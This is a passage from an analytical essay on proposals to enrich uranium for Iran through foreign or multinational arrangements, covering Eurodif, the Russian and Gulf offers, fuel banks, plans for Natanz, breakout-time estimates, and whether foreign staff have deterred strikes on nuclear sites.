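Six days before that report, two women shot dead Georges Besse, the chairman of the carmaker Renault and a former head of Eurodif, outside his home in Paris. Reports from the time do not support Nephew and Clawson's statements that France agreed to repay Iran a week after the killing and that the killers "acknowledged they were acting at Iran's behest". Leaflets in a Paris metro station claimed the murder for Action Directe, a French far-left group, and the police considered them authentic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Leftist Group Says It Killed Renault Chief*. The group had named the unit responsible after a Maoist who died in a clash with a Renault guard in 1972, which suggests that it chose Besse for his job at Renault.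 Time magazine attributed a wave of bombings in Paris that September to Middle Eastern groups but did not blame them for this attack.

The timing is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because France had apparently agreed to pay before Besse died and only the news of the payment came afterwards. For the repayment agreement, MEES, an energy newsletter, cited its own issue of 3 November 1986, published two weeks before his death. According to Wikipedia's *Georges Besse*, a court sentenced four members of Action Directe to life imprisonment in 1989, although they denied responsibility at their trial. Some French writers have continued to suspect Iranian involvement, which is possible but unproven. Moatti (2011) complained in *Avant-Propos* that the precise causes of the murder had still not fully come to light.

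France and Iran nearly settled in July 1991, but at the last moment Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, asked for enriched uranium as well as money, and France refused, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. The newspapers pointed out that Iran had no working nuclear power station. The two sides settled at the end of the year. Iran received $1.6 billion in all for the loan and interest, and French companies received compensation, partly through an export insurer. Iran kept its shares, but under the 1991 agreements it had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium, according to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007).

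Iranian officials say their country paid more than a billion dollars and owned a tenth of the plant but never received any fuel, which they attribute to American pressure on France. France replies that Iran repudiated the contracts in 1979 and that they expired in 1990 anyway. The dates support France's first point. Eurodif was not due to deliver any uranium to Iran until January 1981, nineteen months after Iran had said it would not buy any, and Iran had no reactor to put it in.

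Iran has a better case about what followed. When it changed its mind, its shares gave it no way to insist on fuel. In 2007 France also stopped paying Iran's dividends because Iran's atomic energy organisation was on a UN sanctions list, so the stake in Eurodif then brought Iran no fuel, technology or income. France could give a legal reason for each step, but those reasons would do little to reassure a government deciding whether to depend on a foreign plant.

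### The Russian offer of 2005–2006

Russia revived the idea in November 2005, when France, Germany and Britain were trying to persuade Iran to give up enrichment. The Russian embassy in Tehran delivered the proposal again on 24 December, according to DW's *Iran Rejects Russian Nuclear Offer*. Under the terms described in Loukianova's *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*, Iran would have processed its uranium at home into a solid called uranium tetrafluoride. Plants in Russia would then have converted this to uranium hexafluoride gas and enriched it for Iranian power stations. The two countries would have owned the enrichment business jointly.

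The European Union liked the plan provided that Iranian scientists had no direct part in the enrichment, and Washington also backed it. Both wanted Iran to stop all enrichment at home, including for research. Even a small cascade would have let Iranian engineers practise the skills needed to run a large one. In early January 2006, Iran announced that it would resume what it called research and development. France replied that the IAEA's board had asked for a full suspension of all enrichment-related work, in a statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *Statement by Ministry Spokesperson on Russia's Offer to Enrich Uranium for Iran* (2006).

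On 26 February the head of Iran's nuclear agency, Gholamreza Aghazadeh, announced at Bushehr that Iran and Russia had agreed in principle on a joint venture. His Russian counterpart, Sergei Kiriyenko, said there were almost no organisational, technical or financial obstacles, but called the venture only one element of a broader approach that needed more work, according to Interfax's *Agreement on Russian-Iranian uranium joint venture reached in principle*. Stephen Hadley, the US national security adviser, said it was too soon to judge, according to The Vindicator's *URANIUM Deal pairs Russia with Iran*.

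Neither Aghazadeh nor Kiriyenko would discuss whether Iran would stop enriching at home. According to The Japan Times Weekly's *Iran and Russia* (2006), Moscow had made the deal conditional on Iran formally ending its programme at Natanz, and Iran had refused. The day after the announcement, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, presented the venture as part of a wider effort to ease concerns about Iran, and Moscow said a suspension of enrichment had to be part of it (DW, *Russia Ties Iran Moratorium to Joint Enrichment Deal*, 2006). Talks in Moscow ended on 1 March without a breakthrough.

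Iran's chief negotiator, Ali Larijani, said the United States had made agreement impossible by insisting on sending Iran's case to the Security Council, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Blames U.S. For Scuttling Russian Nuclear Proposal* (2006). His complaint has some merit, because the main thing Iran could gain quickly from the Russian deal was a chance to avert Council action. Lawrence Journal-World's *Russia, Iran make progress on enrichment agreement* reported that an agreement might have deflected action at the IAEA board meeting that began on 6 March. Once the Council was about to take up the matter anyway, Iran had less reason to make concessions.

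On 12 March Iran's foreign ministry said the Russian proposal was no longer on its agenda and it was considering large-scale enrichment at home. A senior Russian member of parliament, Konstantin Kosachev, said this ended the chances of a compromise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Says No to Russian Compromise Proposal*. RFE/RL's *Iran* (2006) reported the same day that Iran also ruled out any proposal that did not guarantee its right to nuclear research. A month later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced that Natanz had enriched uranium to the level of reactor fuel. Iran's envoy to the IAEA then spoke again of a "basic" deal with Russia, but did not say whether it would replace enrichment in Iran, according to Ynetnews' *Iran, Russia strike enrichment deal*.

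Russia and Iran had been using the same phrase for different deals. Russia meant a plant that would replace Natanz, while Iran meant one in addition to Natanz. Only the Russian version would have mattered to a potential attacker, because the Iranian version left Natanz running.

Larijani's complaint does not show whether Iran would have accepted the Russian version under less pressure. Iran's announcement in January, made days before a Russian delegation was due to discuss the offer, suggests it would not have. Iran had suspended enrichment during its talks with the Europeans and thought it had got little in return. The Russian plan would have made that suspension permanent.

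### Angarsk, the Gulf states' offer and the fuel bank

President Vladimir Putin also proposed a broader version of the failed offer. In January 2006, while talks with Iran continued, he called for a network of international fuel centres open to any country and said that Iran was welcome to join. Russia and Kazakhstan founded the first, the International Uranium Enrichment Centre, in 2007 at Angarsk in Siberia.

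Loukianova reports that in November 2008 Russia meant to keep 51% of the centre's shares. Kazakhstan owned 10%, Armenia and Ukraine were each to have 10%, and the remaining 19% had no buyer. Shareholders sit on the management board, where the IAEA is an observer. With 51%, Russia could outvote all the other shareholders combined on any matter decided by simple majority. Members receive dividends and access to enrichment services but not to the technology, and they must give up enriching at home.

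The centre's shareholders do not own any centrifuges. The centre buys enrichment from the Russian plant at Angarsk, which did not plan to install any new centrifuges for it. A shareholder therefore has less than Iran had in Eurodif, because it owns only part of a company that has a contract with the plant.

The terms suited countries that had no enrichment to give up. Kazakhstan, which mines a great deal of uranium, had considered enriching it at home and agreed not to. Both Kazakhstan and Russia were still active in the centre in January 2020, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020), although Kazakhstan had just sold nearly all of its half of a separate enrichment venture with a similar name. Uzbekistan declined to join. Iran would have had to give up enrichment at Natanz in return for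 a 10% share. Russia invited it repeatedly, but Loukianova found no sign that Tehran had seriously considered joining.

In November 2007 Saudi Arabia's foreign minister, Prince Saud al-Faisal, said that the Gulf Arab monarchies had proposed a consortium for all users of enriched uranium in the Middle East, with a plant in a neutral country outside the region. It would give each power station the fuel it needed and make sure that none went into weapons. The plan improved on Angarsk because no great power would have been the host and Iran would have had the same standing as its Arab neighbours, none of which then had a reactor to fuel. Prince Saud said that Iran was considering the idea, but Iran, which had just finished installing nearly 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz, did not stop enriching. A neutral host would have partly addressed Iran's grievance over Eurodif, but Iran would still have had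 to close a plant that it had built in defiance of the Security Council.

A more modest idea is a fuel bank, a reserve of enriched uranium that a country can buy from if its supplier cuts it off for political reasons, which reduces its need for its own enrichment plant. There are two such banks. Russia keeps 120 tonnes at Angarsk under an agreement with the IAEA, enough to run a typical power reactor for several years, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*. The IAEA owns the other, in Kazakhstan. The investor Warren Buffett and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, put $50 million towards it. The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed their agreement in 2015, and the first uranium arrived in 2019.

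A fuel bank gives the countries that use it no ownership stake and does not require them to renounce enrichment. When the IAEA's board approved the Russian reserve, it said the reserve would not affect states' rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That assurance removed one of Iran's usual objections, but it also meant that the bank gave Iran no reason to stop enriching.

Iran could not have counted on the fuel bank in Kazakhstan. A country can draw on it only if the IAEA has found no diversion of its declared nuclear material and the agency's board has no open questions about its safeguards. The board has had open questions about Iran for most of the time since 2003. The countries most likely to lose their suppliers for political reasons are often those with disputed nuclear records, which the bank excludes. Relaxing the rule would mean supplying uranium to a state under suspicion,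 which the bank's donors would be unlikely to accept.

The offers also came too late. When Iran was buying into a plant abroad in 1974, it had no enrichment of its own. By early 2006 it had a pilot plant, and by the end of 2007 a working industrial one, so each new offer required it to give up more for much the same fuel. All of them would also have left Iran dependent on governments that were taking part in sanctions against it, including Russia, which voted for the UN sanctions of December 2006.

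### Russian fuel for Bushehr

Bushehr is a test of whether Iran can rely on a foreign supplier. In February 2005 Russia agreed to fuel the reactor for ten years, with the first delivery due around the middle of 2006. In September 2006 the two countries moved the date to March 2007, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia, Iran Sign Deal to Fuel Bushehr Reactor*. Russia missed that date as well and blamed late Iranian payments. The first fuel arrived in December 2007 and the last of the initial load a month later. The late fuel did not delay the reactor's electricity, because construction was even further behind and the reactor did not supply any until 2011.

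Still, the delay looked political. The Jamestown Foundation's *Tehran Announces New Nuclear Deal with Moscow* reported "abundant evidence" that Moscow had tied supplies for Bushehr to Iran's acceptance of the joint venture. If so, Russia was using the dependence Iran feared to persuade it to accept a venture that would deepen that dependence.

Once the Bushehr reactor was running, Russia delivered fuel regularly, even while other sanctions on Iran were tightening. The Security Council's resolution of December 2006 exempted finished fuel for reactors like this one, but France blocked Iran's dividends from Eurodif under the same resolution. An ordinary purchase contract thus proved more reliable than a shareholding. A supplier that has built the reactor also has its reputation and future orders to protect, and Russia has contracts for more reactors at the site.

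This record addresses only part of the Eurodif grievance. Foreigners will now fuel an Iranian reactor, and in December 2007 President George W. Bush argued that Iran therefore had no need to enrich. But Iran also needs a supplier that will not use fuel as leverage, and Russia's behaviour before 2008 gives Iran reason to doubt that it has one. Nephew and Clawson report that Iranian officials defend enrichment at home as a necessary backup to Russian supply.

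Iran's enrichment industry was too small to serve as a backup fuel supply for Bushehr even before the bombing of June 2025. Iran would also have needed to make fuel assemblies to a Russian design and find about 235 tonnes of natural uranium a year. Nephew and Clawson note that Iran has limited reserves of uranium ore, so a larger enrichment plant would probably have made it dependent on foreign uranium instead of foreign fuel.

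Iran could protect itself against a Russian fuel cutoff more cheaply by buying several years of finished fuel in advance and storing it at Bushehr under IAEA seal. It would then have years to find another supplier. But each year of supply would put another 20 tonnes of enriched uranium on Iranian soil, which governments that suspect a hidden centrifuge plant would not welcome.

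## A plant in Iran run with foreign partners

Iran made its own offer two months before Russia's proposal. On 17 September 2005 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told the UN that Iran was "prepared to engage in serious partnership" with other countries to enrich uranium in Iran (quoted in Responsible Statecraft). The same year Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, offered to share the technology with the Gulf states. In an exchange of letters (Bernstein, Luers and colleagues), the physicist Jeremy Bernstein quoted a more specific Iranian invitation, which proposed that "concerned countries" become partners in the management, production and technology of the plant at Natanz.

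In May 2008 Iran sent the six powers a package of proposals on security, trade and nuclear energy. The package included a plan for consortia to enrich uranium and make fuel in different parts of the world, including Iran, but gave no terms for them. Iran had still not said whether its partners could overrule it, or whether it would give up the right to build other plants alone.

Iranian negotiators had been more specific about limits on enrichment than about foreign partners. Mousavian (2015), in *The Iran nuclear dilemma*, recalls that the team he belonged to offered to cap enrichment at 5% and either export all the enriched uranium or turn it into fuel rods. Those terms mattered more to a potential attacker than a foreign share in Natanz, because they would have kept Iran from stockpiling enriched gas.

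### Three plans for Natanz

Scholars in the United States worked out the terms that Iran had left open. Thomson and Forden drew up the first plan in 2005. Thomson had been head of policy planning at the British Foreign Office, and Forden had been an analyst for the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. They summarised it a year later in *Multilateral Enrichment in Iran Is An Investment in Nonproliferation*, published in The Forward. Under the plan, Iran, France, Germany and the United Kingdom would sign a treaty setting up a commercial partnership, with the governments as shareholders. Iran would lease all its enrichment equipment to the partnership. The board would hire an international company to run the plant, and non-Iranians would make up most of every shift.

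In the boldest part of the plan, the partnership would start with Iran's P1 centrifuges, an inefficient early model, and replace them with far better ones leased from Urenco. These would arrive in batches over seven years or more, up to a total of about 50,000. To keep each side's technology hidden from the other, only Iranians would handle the sensitive parts of the P1s, and only Urenco's staff would handle those of the new machines. The finished plant could fuel the 20 reactors that Iran hoped to have by 2035 with about half its output. It would sell its fuel on the world market, with Iran as a customer like any other.

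Thomson and Forden offered Iran a real industry, which the P1 centrifuges could never have provided, in return for control over how the industry worked. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis liked the general approach but doubted that Iran would accept these terms (Lewis (2006), in *Best Option in a Bad Situation*).

In March 2008, the retired American ambassadors William Luers and Thomas Pickering and the security scholar Jim Walsh published a less demanding plan for Iran in The New York Review of Books. It followed five years of private meetings between former American diplomats and Iranian policy advisers. Iran would keep its existing plants and centrifuges but manage them through a consortium with at least two other governments, perhaps France and Germany. The consortium would own any new plants and centrifuges. Iran would do no work on nuclear fuel outside the consortium, including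 research, and would keep its military out of the programme.

To deter an Iranian takeover, Luers, Pickering and Walsh proposed that the Security Council authorise the plant in a resolution that would also punish Iran automatically if it nationalised the plant or left the NPT. Since the Council would have voted in advance, no member could veto the penalties afterwards. The "snapback" clause of the 2015 agreement later worked in a similar way. But they also counted on Iran's fear of a "possible military response", so their plan would have kept the threat of bombing, with a takeover as the trigger. Luers called the plan "the best of a bad lot" in an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations (2008) and did not expect the Bush administration to accept it.

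The third plan dates from June 2015, a few weeks before the nuclear agreement, and deals with what would happen when the agreement's limits expired. Glaser, Mian and von Hippel (2015), three researchers at Princeton, proposed in the journal Science that the parties use the next ten years to turn Natanz into a multinational plant. Iran's neighbours and some of the six powers would buy shares, paying what the same capacity would cost in a large commercial plant, so Iran would have to keep subsidising Natanz until it could compete. In return, von Hippel wrote in *A Really Good Idea* (The National Interest, 2015), the partners would get full access to the associated facilities and a say in how Iran managed them.

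No foreign centrifuges would enter Iran under this plan. Glaser and colleagues say Iran's own technology would not spread either, because all six powers already know how to enrich uranium. That reasoning does not apply to Iran's neighbours. Saudi engineers with full access to Natanz would learn a great deal, and a Saudi prince had just promised to match whatever Iran had.

| | Thomson and Forden | Luers, Pickering and Walsh | Glaser and colleagues |
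|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Treaty partnership of four governments, which leases Iran's equipment | Iran owns existing plants; the consortium owns new ones | Iran sells shares in Natanz |
| Staffing | Non-Iranian majority on every shift | International managers and staff alongside Iranians | Full access for partners; no rule on shifts |
| Technology | Iranian centrifuges first, then sealed Urenco machines | Iranian centrifuges, plus new ones owned jointly | Iranian centrifuges only |
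| Enriched uranium | For sale on the world market | Partners share the revenue from fuel | Fuel for Bushehr |
| Response to a takeover | Self-destruct devices; retaliation by the owners | Automatic UN penalties; possible military action | No specific measure |

These plans covered people and machines more fully than storage of the enriched uranium. *New multilateral approaches solving the nuclear energy dispute with Iran* (Heireng, Moezzi and Kippe, 2010), from a Norwegian defence institute, covered storage in more detail. Under its proposal, Iran would do the enriching and its partners, either Kazakhstan and South Africa or six Gulf states, would handle every other step. Iran would have to agree not to store any enriched uranium on its soil.

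The Princeton plan also changed. Ahmad and Snyder (2016) backed it as a way to keep Iran's programme transparent after the limits expired, and hoped that other states in the region would then forgo their own plants. Mousavian (2025), in *Beyond Iran*, proposed a Persian Gulf consortium as the first of two steps towards ridding the region of nuclear weapons. Von Hippel had once suggested buying into Natanz, but by April 2026 he and Mousavian were recommending that the plant move out of Iran to a neutral country.

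### What Urenco's partners control

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo, which created Urenco, on 4 March 1970. It took effect in July 1971, according to the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Part of the motive was a lingering worry that West Germany might want nuclear weapons. That makes Urenco a better precedent for Iran than an ordinary business venture, although its members were already allies.

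Shareholders from each of the three countries hold a third of the company (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). The governments exercise control separately through a Joint Committee, which a British minister told Parliament in December 1969 would supervise safeguards, security and agreements with other countries (Hansard, 1969). The company's managers can therefore decide how much enrichment to sell, but they cannot send centrifuges to a new country without the governments' approval.

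The committee has less power over its own members. *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) finds nothing in the treaties that would let the other partners forbid a British military enrichment plant. The committee has no explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a member or attach conditions to them, but the partners could still block the supply through the corporate structure of the Enrichment Technology Company, which holds Urenco's centrifuge technology. Britain already had nuclear weapons when it signed the Treaty of Almelo, so its partners had little reason to guard against a British bomb. Iran's partners would need a written veto to guard against an Iranian one, and the treaty does not contain one.

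Urenco's plant in New Mexico is also a working example of a black box. It operates under the 1992 Treaty of Washington, which applies the conditions of the Treaty of Almelo to the United States (Urenco). *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn't dead* (Squassoni, 2026) lists what a black box is meant to hide: the materials, dimensions and speed of the rotors, the bearings, and the way the centrifuges connect. Even in New Mexico, a few American regulators and employees have received classified design information because they needed it to keep the plant safe.

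Squassoni writes about a possible American-supplied plant in Saudi Arabia, but several of her questions apply to Iran. Plant operators consider a look inside a cascade hall revealing, but IAEA inspectors insist on entering. A host state might have to let foreign inspectors into rooms that its own citizens could not enter. It would also be responsible for the safety of a plant it did not fully understand. Squassoni wants Congress to ask how anyone could stop Saudi Arabia from nationalising the plant, a question that Thomson and Forden tried to answer twenty years earlier.

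A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who stole Urenco's designs, worked for a Dutch laboratory that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974, while working at the partner company itself, he gained access to classified centrifuge designs, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A Dutch government investigation later examined what he had taken. Investigators found further evidence in Iran and Libya in 2003 and 2004, after Khan's network had sold both countries the technology. Iran's P1 and P2 centrifuges are two early Urenco models, as Albright (2007) told the US Congress.

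Iran says its suppliers drove it to buy from Khan. It had tried to buy an enrichment plant openly from Russia in the 1990s, but Russia cancelled the contract under American pressure, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Written Evidence*, submitted to the British Parliament. This explains why Iran turned to the black market, but not why it then hid its purchases from the IAEA.

The theft happened three years after the Treaty of Almelo took effect, so a committee of three friendly governments was not enough to prevent it. Thomson and Forden would have taken a larger risk by putting thousands of Urenco's best machines in the country that had benefited from the first theft. Thomson replied that the newer technology would be harder to copy (Thomson, in *Open letter to the UK Government*). That is probably true over a few months, but it is much less reassuring over a decade or two, which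 is about how long Iran took to get from Khan's drawings to its own advanced centrifuges.

### How fast a seized plant could make a bomb's worth

Suppose the host expels its partners and turns the whole plant over to weapons-grade uranium. The time it needs, in days, is roughly

R + 365 × W/S

where R is the time spent rearranging the plant, W is the separative work for one bomb, and S is the plant's capacity in SWU a year.

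Using the IAEA's 25 kg of uranium-235 as one bomb's worth, Glaser and colleagues put W, the enrichment work needed, at about 4,700 SWU from natural uranium, 1,800 from uranium at 3.5%, and 500 from uranium at 20%. They give the Bushehr reactor's annual fuel needs as 27 tonnes of 3.5% uranium, which takes a little over 100,000 SWU to produce. A plant with that annual capacity could enrich one bomb's worth from natural uranium in about 17 days. Holdren's slightly different figures give 12 or 13 days.

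The table sets R to zero and compares three sizes of plant. The largest is the one Thomson and Forden had in mind. Lewis (2006), in *Forden and Thomson in JIR*, gives its capacity as five million SWU a year.

| Plant | Capacity (SWU a year) | From natural uranium | From 3.5% | From 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit under the 2015 agreement | about 5,000 | 11 months | 4 months | 5 weeks |
| Fuel for one reactor | 100,000 | 17 days | 7 days | 2 days |
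| Thomson and Forden's plant | 5,000,000 | 8 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour |

Nobody could achieve the shorter times, because the formula assumes that every centrifuge does useful work from the first minute, that the host has all the feed it needs, and that cascades built for reactor fuel are equally good at making weapons-grade uranium. Like breakout time, it also excludes the time needed to build the bomb.

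Rearranging the plant would also take time, but how much is uncertain. Glaser and colleagues say only that operators could reconnect the cascades "quickly", and note that Iran linked pairs of cascades in 2010 to go from 3.5% to just under 20%. If rearranging took 30 days, an illustrative figure, the one-reactor plant would need 47 days starting from natural uranium and 37 starting from its own product. Thomson and Forden's plant would need 30 days either way.

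Beyond a certain size, extra capacity hardly brings the first bomb any closer, but it does affect how many can follow. Glaser and colleagues calculate that a plant built for Bushehr could make enough material for 20 bombs a year from natural uranium, or for 50 from uranium enriched to 3.5%. On the same assumptions, Thomson and Forden's plant could make enough for about a thousand a year from natural uranium.

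The plans also looked safer in early 2008, when Iran had about 3,000 centrifuges, than they would have once Iran had built the more than 50,000 it was planning. At the 0.7–1 SWU a year that Glaser and colleagues give for Iran's first model, 3,000 centrifuges would have needed about two years to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium, even if they had all worked properly. That would have given UN penalties time to hurt Iran. With more than 50,000, it would have taken between five and seven weeks, and the automatic sanctions that Luers, Pickering and Walsh proposed would barely have begun to take effect.

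Exporting the enriched uranium would gain more time at a small plant than at a large one. By the formula for separative work, one bomb takes about 800 kg of uranium enriched to 3.5%, if the plant's waste still contains 0.4% uranium-235, as Glaser and colleagues assume. A plant sized to fuel Bushehr would produce that much in 11 days, so weekly shipments would keep the host from taking the faster route to a bomb, which is to start from enriched uranium. But the shipments would gain the partners only about ten days, because a plant that large is quick even with natural uranium. At a plant of the size the 2015 agreement allowed, weekly shipments would gain them about seven months.

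Reversing the calculation gives a limit on the plant's size. The IAEA's expert group had hoped for a warning within three months. For a takeover to last 90 days, if R is 30 days and the host has no enriched uranium, the plant must have no more than about 29,000 SWU a year, less than a third of what Bushehr needs. If the host can keep a stock of uranium enriched to 3.5%, the limit drops to about 11,000 SWU a year. A plant that small gives Iran none of the commercial benefits that Thomson and Forden hoped would win it over.

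### Devices that would wreck the centrifuges

Thomson and Forden still wanted a large plant, but proposed to make it unusable if Iran seized it. Lewis quotes their explanation from Jane's Intelligence Review. Urenco's T-21 centrifuge spins on a complicated bearing that is very hard to make. The designers could make the bearing break if anyone stopped the rotor to convert the plant to highly enriched uranium, or make the spinning rotor smash into its casing. Iran would then need what they called "a major development programme lasting many years" before it could use the machines. The T-21 is 50 times as powerful as the P1, and its complexity would be a safeguard because Iran would find it harder to repair.

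If the devices worked, they would do much of what a bombing raid does. But they would have to work almost every time, because each centrifuge has so much capacity. Five million SWU a year from 50,000 machines is 100 SWU each, so 47 surviving centrifuges could in principle enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb in a year. To keep the host below that rate, the devices would need to wreck more than 99.9% of the plant. In a plant for one reactor, with about 1,000 such machines, about 95% would be enough. These figures count only separative work, and a few dozen centrifuges may be too few to form a useful cascade.

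The trigger works only when the rotor stops, so it protects the plant only if conversion requires stopping the rotor. Thomson and Forden also argued that the device would cause little trouble in normal use, because operators almost never stop the rotors. But a long power cut would stop them, and sabotage might too, so Iran would be accepting a plant that an enemy could destroy by attacking its electricity supply.

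Iran would also have political reasons to refuse. After Eurodif, it wanted a fuel supply that no foreign government could shut off, and these machines would contain devices for doing that. An excluded state such as Israel would worry that the devices might not work, and Urenco would probably not let it examine the bearings to check.

This method would not be very effective under the other two plans. Iran builds and repairs its own centrifuges, so it could probably find and remove a device or replace the damaged machines. Joint owners have to choose between Iranian machines, which reveal no foreign secrets but leave Iran able to carry on alone, and foreign machines, which give the partners leverage but put a much more powerful plant within Iran's reach.

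### Training and cover for a secret plant

Instead of seizing the plant, Iran might keep the partnership going, learn from its foreign colleagues and enrich uranium for weapons somewhere else. Luers, Pickering and Walsh admitted that Iranian technicians would gain new knowledge. They even offered this as an inducement, because foreign managers could help Iran solve the problems that had kept its cascades from running at full capacity. They considered it unclear whether the extra knowledge would prove decisive, or whether Iran would have acquired it anyway.

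This was a serious weakness at the time, because running cascades reliably was the skill Iran most obviously lacked, and Iranians who learned it from foreign engineers at Natanz could have used it at any other plant. Thomson and Forden were more careful, since their black boxes would have hidden the best technology. They still expected Iranians to gain from doing sophisticated work beside Western technicians, but not "automatically or quickly".

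The objection is much weaker now because Iran has since taught itself. By 2021 it was enriching to 60%, partly with its own advanced centrifuges. Under the Princeton plan, foreign partners would watch Iranians run Iranian machines and would have little to teach them. Iran could still learn from a partner who brought better machines, so Nephew and Clawson want any agreement to bar it from receiving advanced centrifuges or foreign technical help.

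Supporters reply that foreign colleagues would also make a secret plant harder to hide. Thomson and Forden argued that secret work would be harder under their scheme "than under any other", because outsiders would understand what Iran's specialists were doing. Foreign colleagues would know who the best engineers were and might ask where they had gone if they disappeared. If they also had access to the workshops, they could notice when more rotors left the workshops than arrived at Natanz. Luers, Pickering and Walsh added that governments rarely try to cheat during active inspections and tend to wait until the inspectors have left.

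Iran's record doesn't fit that last claim well. Iran built its second enrichment plant, at Fordow, while IAEA inspectors were regularly visiting Natanz, and its existence became public only in 2009. The inspectors had no right to follow Iran's engineers around or count every centrifuge part, so this doesn't prove that resident partners would have missed it too. But people who work in one plant can easily fail to learn about another, especially if the host recruits a separate team for it.

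Foreign partners would also have to make up for the cover that a declared plant provides for secret enrichment. Iran could attribute purchases and traces of uranium to the plant, whereas under zero enrichment they would be grounds for alarm. The IAEA's expert group had warned about this problem, and Squassoni now expects it in Saudi Arabia.

The promise not to enrich anywhere else, which Thomson and Forden required, would make a violation easier to prove. Under ordinary safeguards, Iran could argue about when it had to declare a new plant, as it did over Fordow. If it had promised its partners to have only one plant, it could not make that argument, and a single undeclared cascade would show that it had broken the treaty. Someone would still have to find the cascade, and the partners' best chance of doing so would be access to Iran's centrifuge workshops and purchasing records, rather than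 more engineers at Natanz.

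## Whether foreign staff and property protect a nuclear site

Supporters of a shared plant also hoped that governments would hesitate to bomb a site with foreign engineers and investment. Nobody built such a plant in Iran, so the nearest evidence comes from reactors that foreign companies built or helped to run. Israel destroyed one of these, Osirak in Iraq, in 1981. Iraq repeatedly bombed another, at Bushehr in Iran, during the 1980s, but Israel and the United States left the working reactor there standing in 2025 and 2026.

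### Osirak, 1981

Iraq bought Osirak, a research reactor, from France in the 1970s, and French and Italian technicians worked on it at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Their presence did not deter the first attack on the site, which Iranian jets damaged on 30 September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded Iran. The French staff left overland for Jordan, and the news agency JTA later reported that they were about to return to work. Yet Iranian officials have since suggested that foreign partners would help protect Iran's own plants.

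France also relied on its technicians to prevent misuse. After the Israeli raid, the head of its atomic energy agency said that Iraq would have had to dismiss the French staff before it could use the reactor for weapons, and that France would then have cut off the fuel, according to JTA correspondent Eytan. A cutoff would have had some effect, because Iraq had received only about 12.5 kg of highly enriched fuel, roughly half of what the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. Thomson and Forden later made a similar argument for putting Western staff in Natanz.

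Foreign involvement at Osirak did not reassure Israel, which had no people there and had failed to persuade France to stop helping Iraq. At the UN Security Council's *2284th Meeting* (1981), Niger's delegate complained that Israel had ignored both the IAEA's safeguards and the international co-operation behind the project.

Israel considered the foreign involvement in the site before the raid. Its cabinet approved the attack in October 1980 by ten votes to six, and the ministers disagreed mainly about the political consequences abroad. Opponents feared, among other things, that it would damage relations with France.

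Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on Sunday 7 June 1981. The Government of Israel's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981) says that the government chose a Sunday because it assumed the 100–150 foreign experts would be away on the Christian day of rest. The letter also says that no foreigners were hurt, but the bombs killed a French engineer and ten Iraqi soldiers.

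Reports differ on whether the technicians had the day off. Kroeger (1981) wrote in *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* that most of them did. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Political fallout from Israeli strike on Baghdad reactor spreads around the globe*, the French had worked that Sunday, as foreign companies in Iraq normally did, but most had already returned to their quarters 500 metres away. If so, the early-evening timing probably saved more lives than the choice of day.

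Israel also wanted to attack before the reactor started up, which it expected to happen in July or September. The government wrote that no Israeli government could have contemplated bombing the reactor once it was "hot", because the fallout would have harmed tens of thousands of people in Baghdad. This belief shaped Israel's decision, although an analyst at the Congressional Research Service thought lethal exposures in the city very unlikely.

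The expected start-up therefore gave Israel a deadline. The arrival of foreign staff at a shared plant could create a similar one. If their presence would protect the plant, a state that wanted to destroy it would have a reason to attack before they came.

France's response did Israel little harm. The French government condemned the raid and asked the Security Council to demand reparations, but the prime minister said that President François Mitterrand's planned visit to Israel would go ahead. Israel agreed to compensate the dead engineer's family. The United States held back a few fighter aircraft for about two months.

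The raid had a greater effect on France's dealings with Iraq. France withdrew all but a skeleton staff and re-examined the contract, which the new government had promised to do before the attack. In January 1982 France was offering to rebuild the reactor only with fuel unsuitable for weapons and under permanent IAEA control, JTA reported. The talks broke down around 1984, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and in 1987 Prime Minister Jacques Chirac called the issue "definitely closed" (JTA). Iraq apparently shifted its weapons effort to uranium enrichment, with no French technicians there to observe it.

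Foreign involvement did not deter Israel in 2007 either, when it bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. According to unconfirmed reports, ten North Koreans were among the dead. But Israel had no relations with North Korea to lose, so the case is weaker evidence than Osirak.

### The Iraqi raids on Bushehr, 1984–1988

The West German company Kraftwerk Union left two unfinished power reactors at Bushehr after the Iranian revolution. In 1984 it looked into resuming work but declined to while Iran and Iraq were at war. Iraq bombed the site several times between March 1984 and July 1988. A raid in November 1987 killed a West German working there, and Iraq attacked again the following summer.

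These raids are weaker evidence about preventive attacks, because the two countries were already at war and Iraq was bombing many kinds of Iranian industry. It is hard to tell how much Iraq feared the reactors themselves. Neither reactor contained fuel, so Iraq did not have to worry about fallout. Germans were sometimes at the site, but their presence did not stop the bombing, and the war kept the German company from returning to finish the plant.

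### Bushehr in June 2025

Russia later completed one reactor at the site and is building two more. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Russia had up to 600 people there, including 250 permanent workers, according to L'Orient Today's *Situation at Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant is 'normal', Russian official says*.

President Vladimir Putin asked Israel and the United States to keep Russia's nuclear staff in Iran safe. On 20 June he said Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had agreed and President Trump had promised his support, TASS reported. Putin said Russia was not evacuating its staff, although Rosatom, the state nuclear company, had already withdrawn some workers on temporary assignment.

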